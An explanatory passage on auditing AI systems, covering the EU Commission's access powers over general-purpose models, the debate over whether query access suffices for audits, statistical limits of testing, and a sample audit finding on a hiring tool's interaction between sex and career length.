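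Regulators in the European Union now have stronger powers over general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate these models to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when other information is insufficient. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to the models, including source code, model weights, the hosting infrastructure and any access the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to turn off logging of the Commission's tests, which makes it harder for the provider to learn what the examiners are looking for. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. It doesn't cover specialized models such as a lender's credit score, and it gives independent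 researchers no access unless the Commission appoints them.

### Is query access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit, and that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so examiners have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss unusual failures. With access to gradients, they can search for failures much more efficiently. In an interaction test, they could search for contexts with a large mixed difference instead of drawing contexts at random. Documentation and training data also help examiners choose what to test.

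Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least query access. The same training data and procedure can produce models that behave very differently, so only tests of the finished model show what that model does. The same test works on any system with the same kinds of inputs and outputs, and examiners can run it before release and on cases that haven't yet occurred. Query access also reveals less about trade secrets than access to the code would. Human recruiters could hide their real preferences during an audit, whereas Cen and Alur consider AI systems easy to query repeatedly.

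Cen and Alur accept that queries are not enough for every purpose, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In testing for interactions, the value of access beyond queries depends mostly on the test's result. Queries alone can show that two inputs interact, and seeing the code wouldn't make that finding more certain. But the code can make a null result much stronger. If it adds up a separate score for each input, the examiner can rule out interactions in every context, which no number of random queries could do. The weights of a large neural network don't provide such a simple answer, however, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models is still an open problem.

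The limit of 3/n is a weaker guarantee because it assumes that the contexts are a random sample and that the system does not change. It may be enough for a lender's typical applicants, but not for a system where one rare failure could be catastrophic.

Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption, so it determines who has the burden of proof. If the law presumes that sex and career length don't interact in a hiring tool, the examiner has to find an interaction. If it presumes that they do, the provider has to show that any interaction is rare or small. To show that it occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts, the provider would need to test tens of thousands of them.

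### How to word a finding

Casper and colleagues recommend that audit reports state what access the auditors had and what methods they used. For an interaction, the report also needs the choices that the examiner wrote down before the first query. Suppose that a hiring tool has an interaction in only some applications. The finding could read:

From 2 to 6 November 2026, we sent 240,000 test queries to version 4.1 of the hiring tool, which returns a probability of an interview. We had no access to its code, weights or training data. Repeated queries gave identical results, and the tool reproduced all 300 past results we chose at random from employers' records. We then drew 30,000 applications at random from last year's file and changed only the applicant's sex and career length (4 or 15 years). In 412 applications (1.4%, 95% confidence interval 1.2% to 1.5%), the longer career raised the probability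 by at least 5 percentage points more for men than for women, so the effects of sex and career length on the probability do not simply add in these applications. The same test for sex and two types of degree found no interaction of 5 points or more. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 applications like last year's have one that large. Some of the combinations we tested are rare among real applicants. We do not know how the tool produces the interaction between sex and career length, whether anyone intended it, or whether career length predicts job performance differently for men and women. These results apply only to version 4.1, and a retrained version would need a new test.
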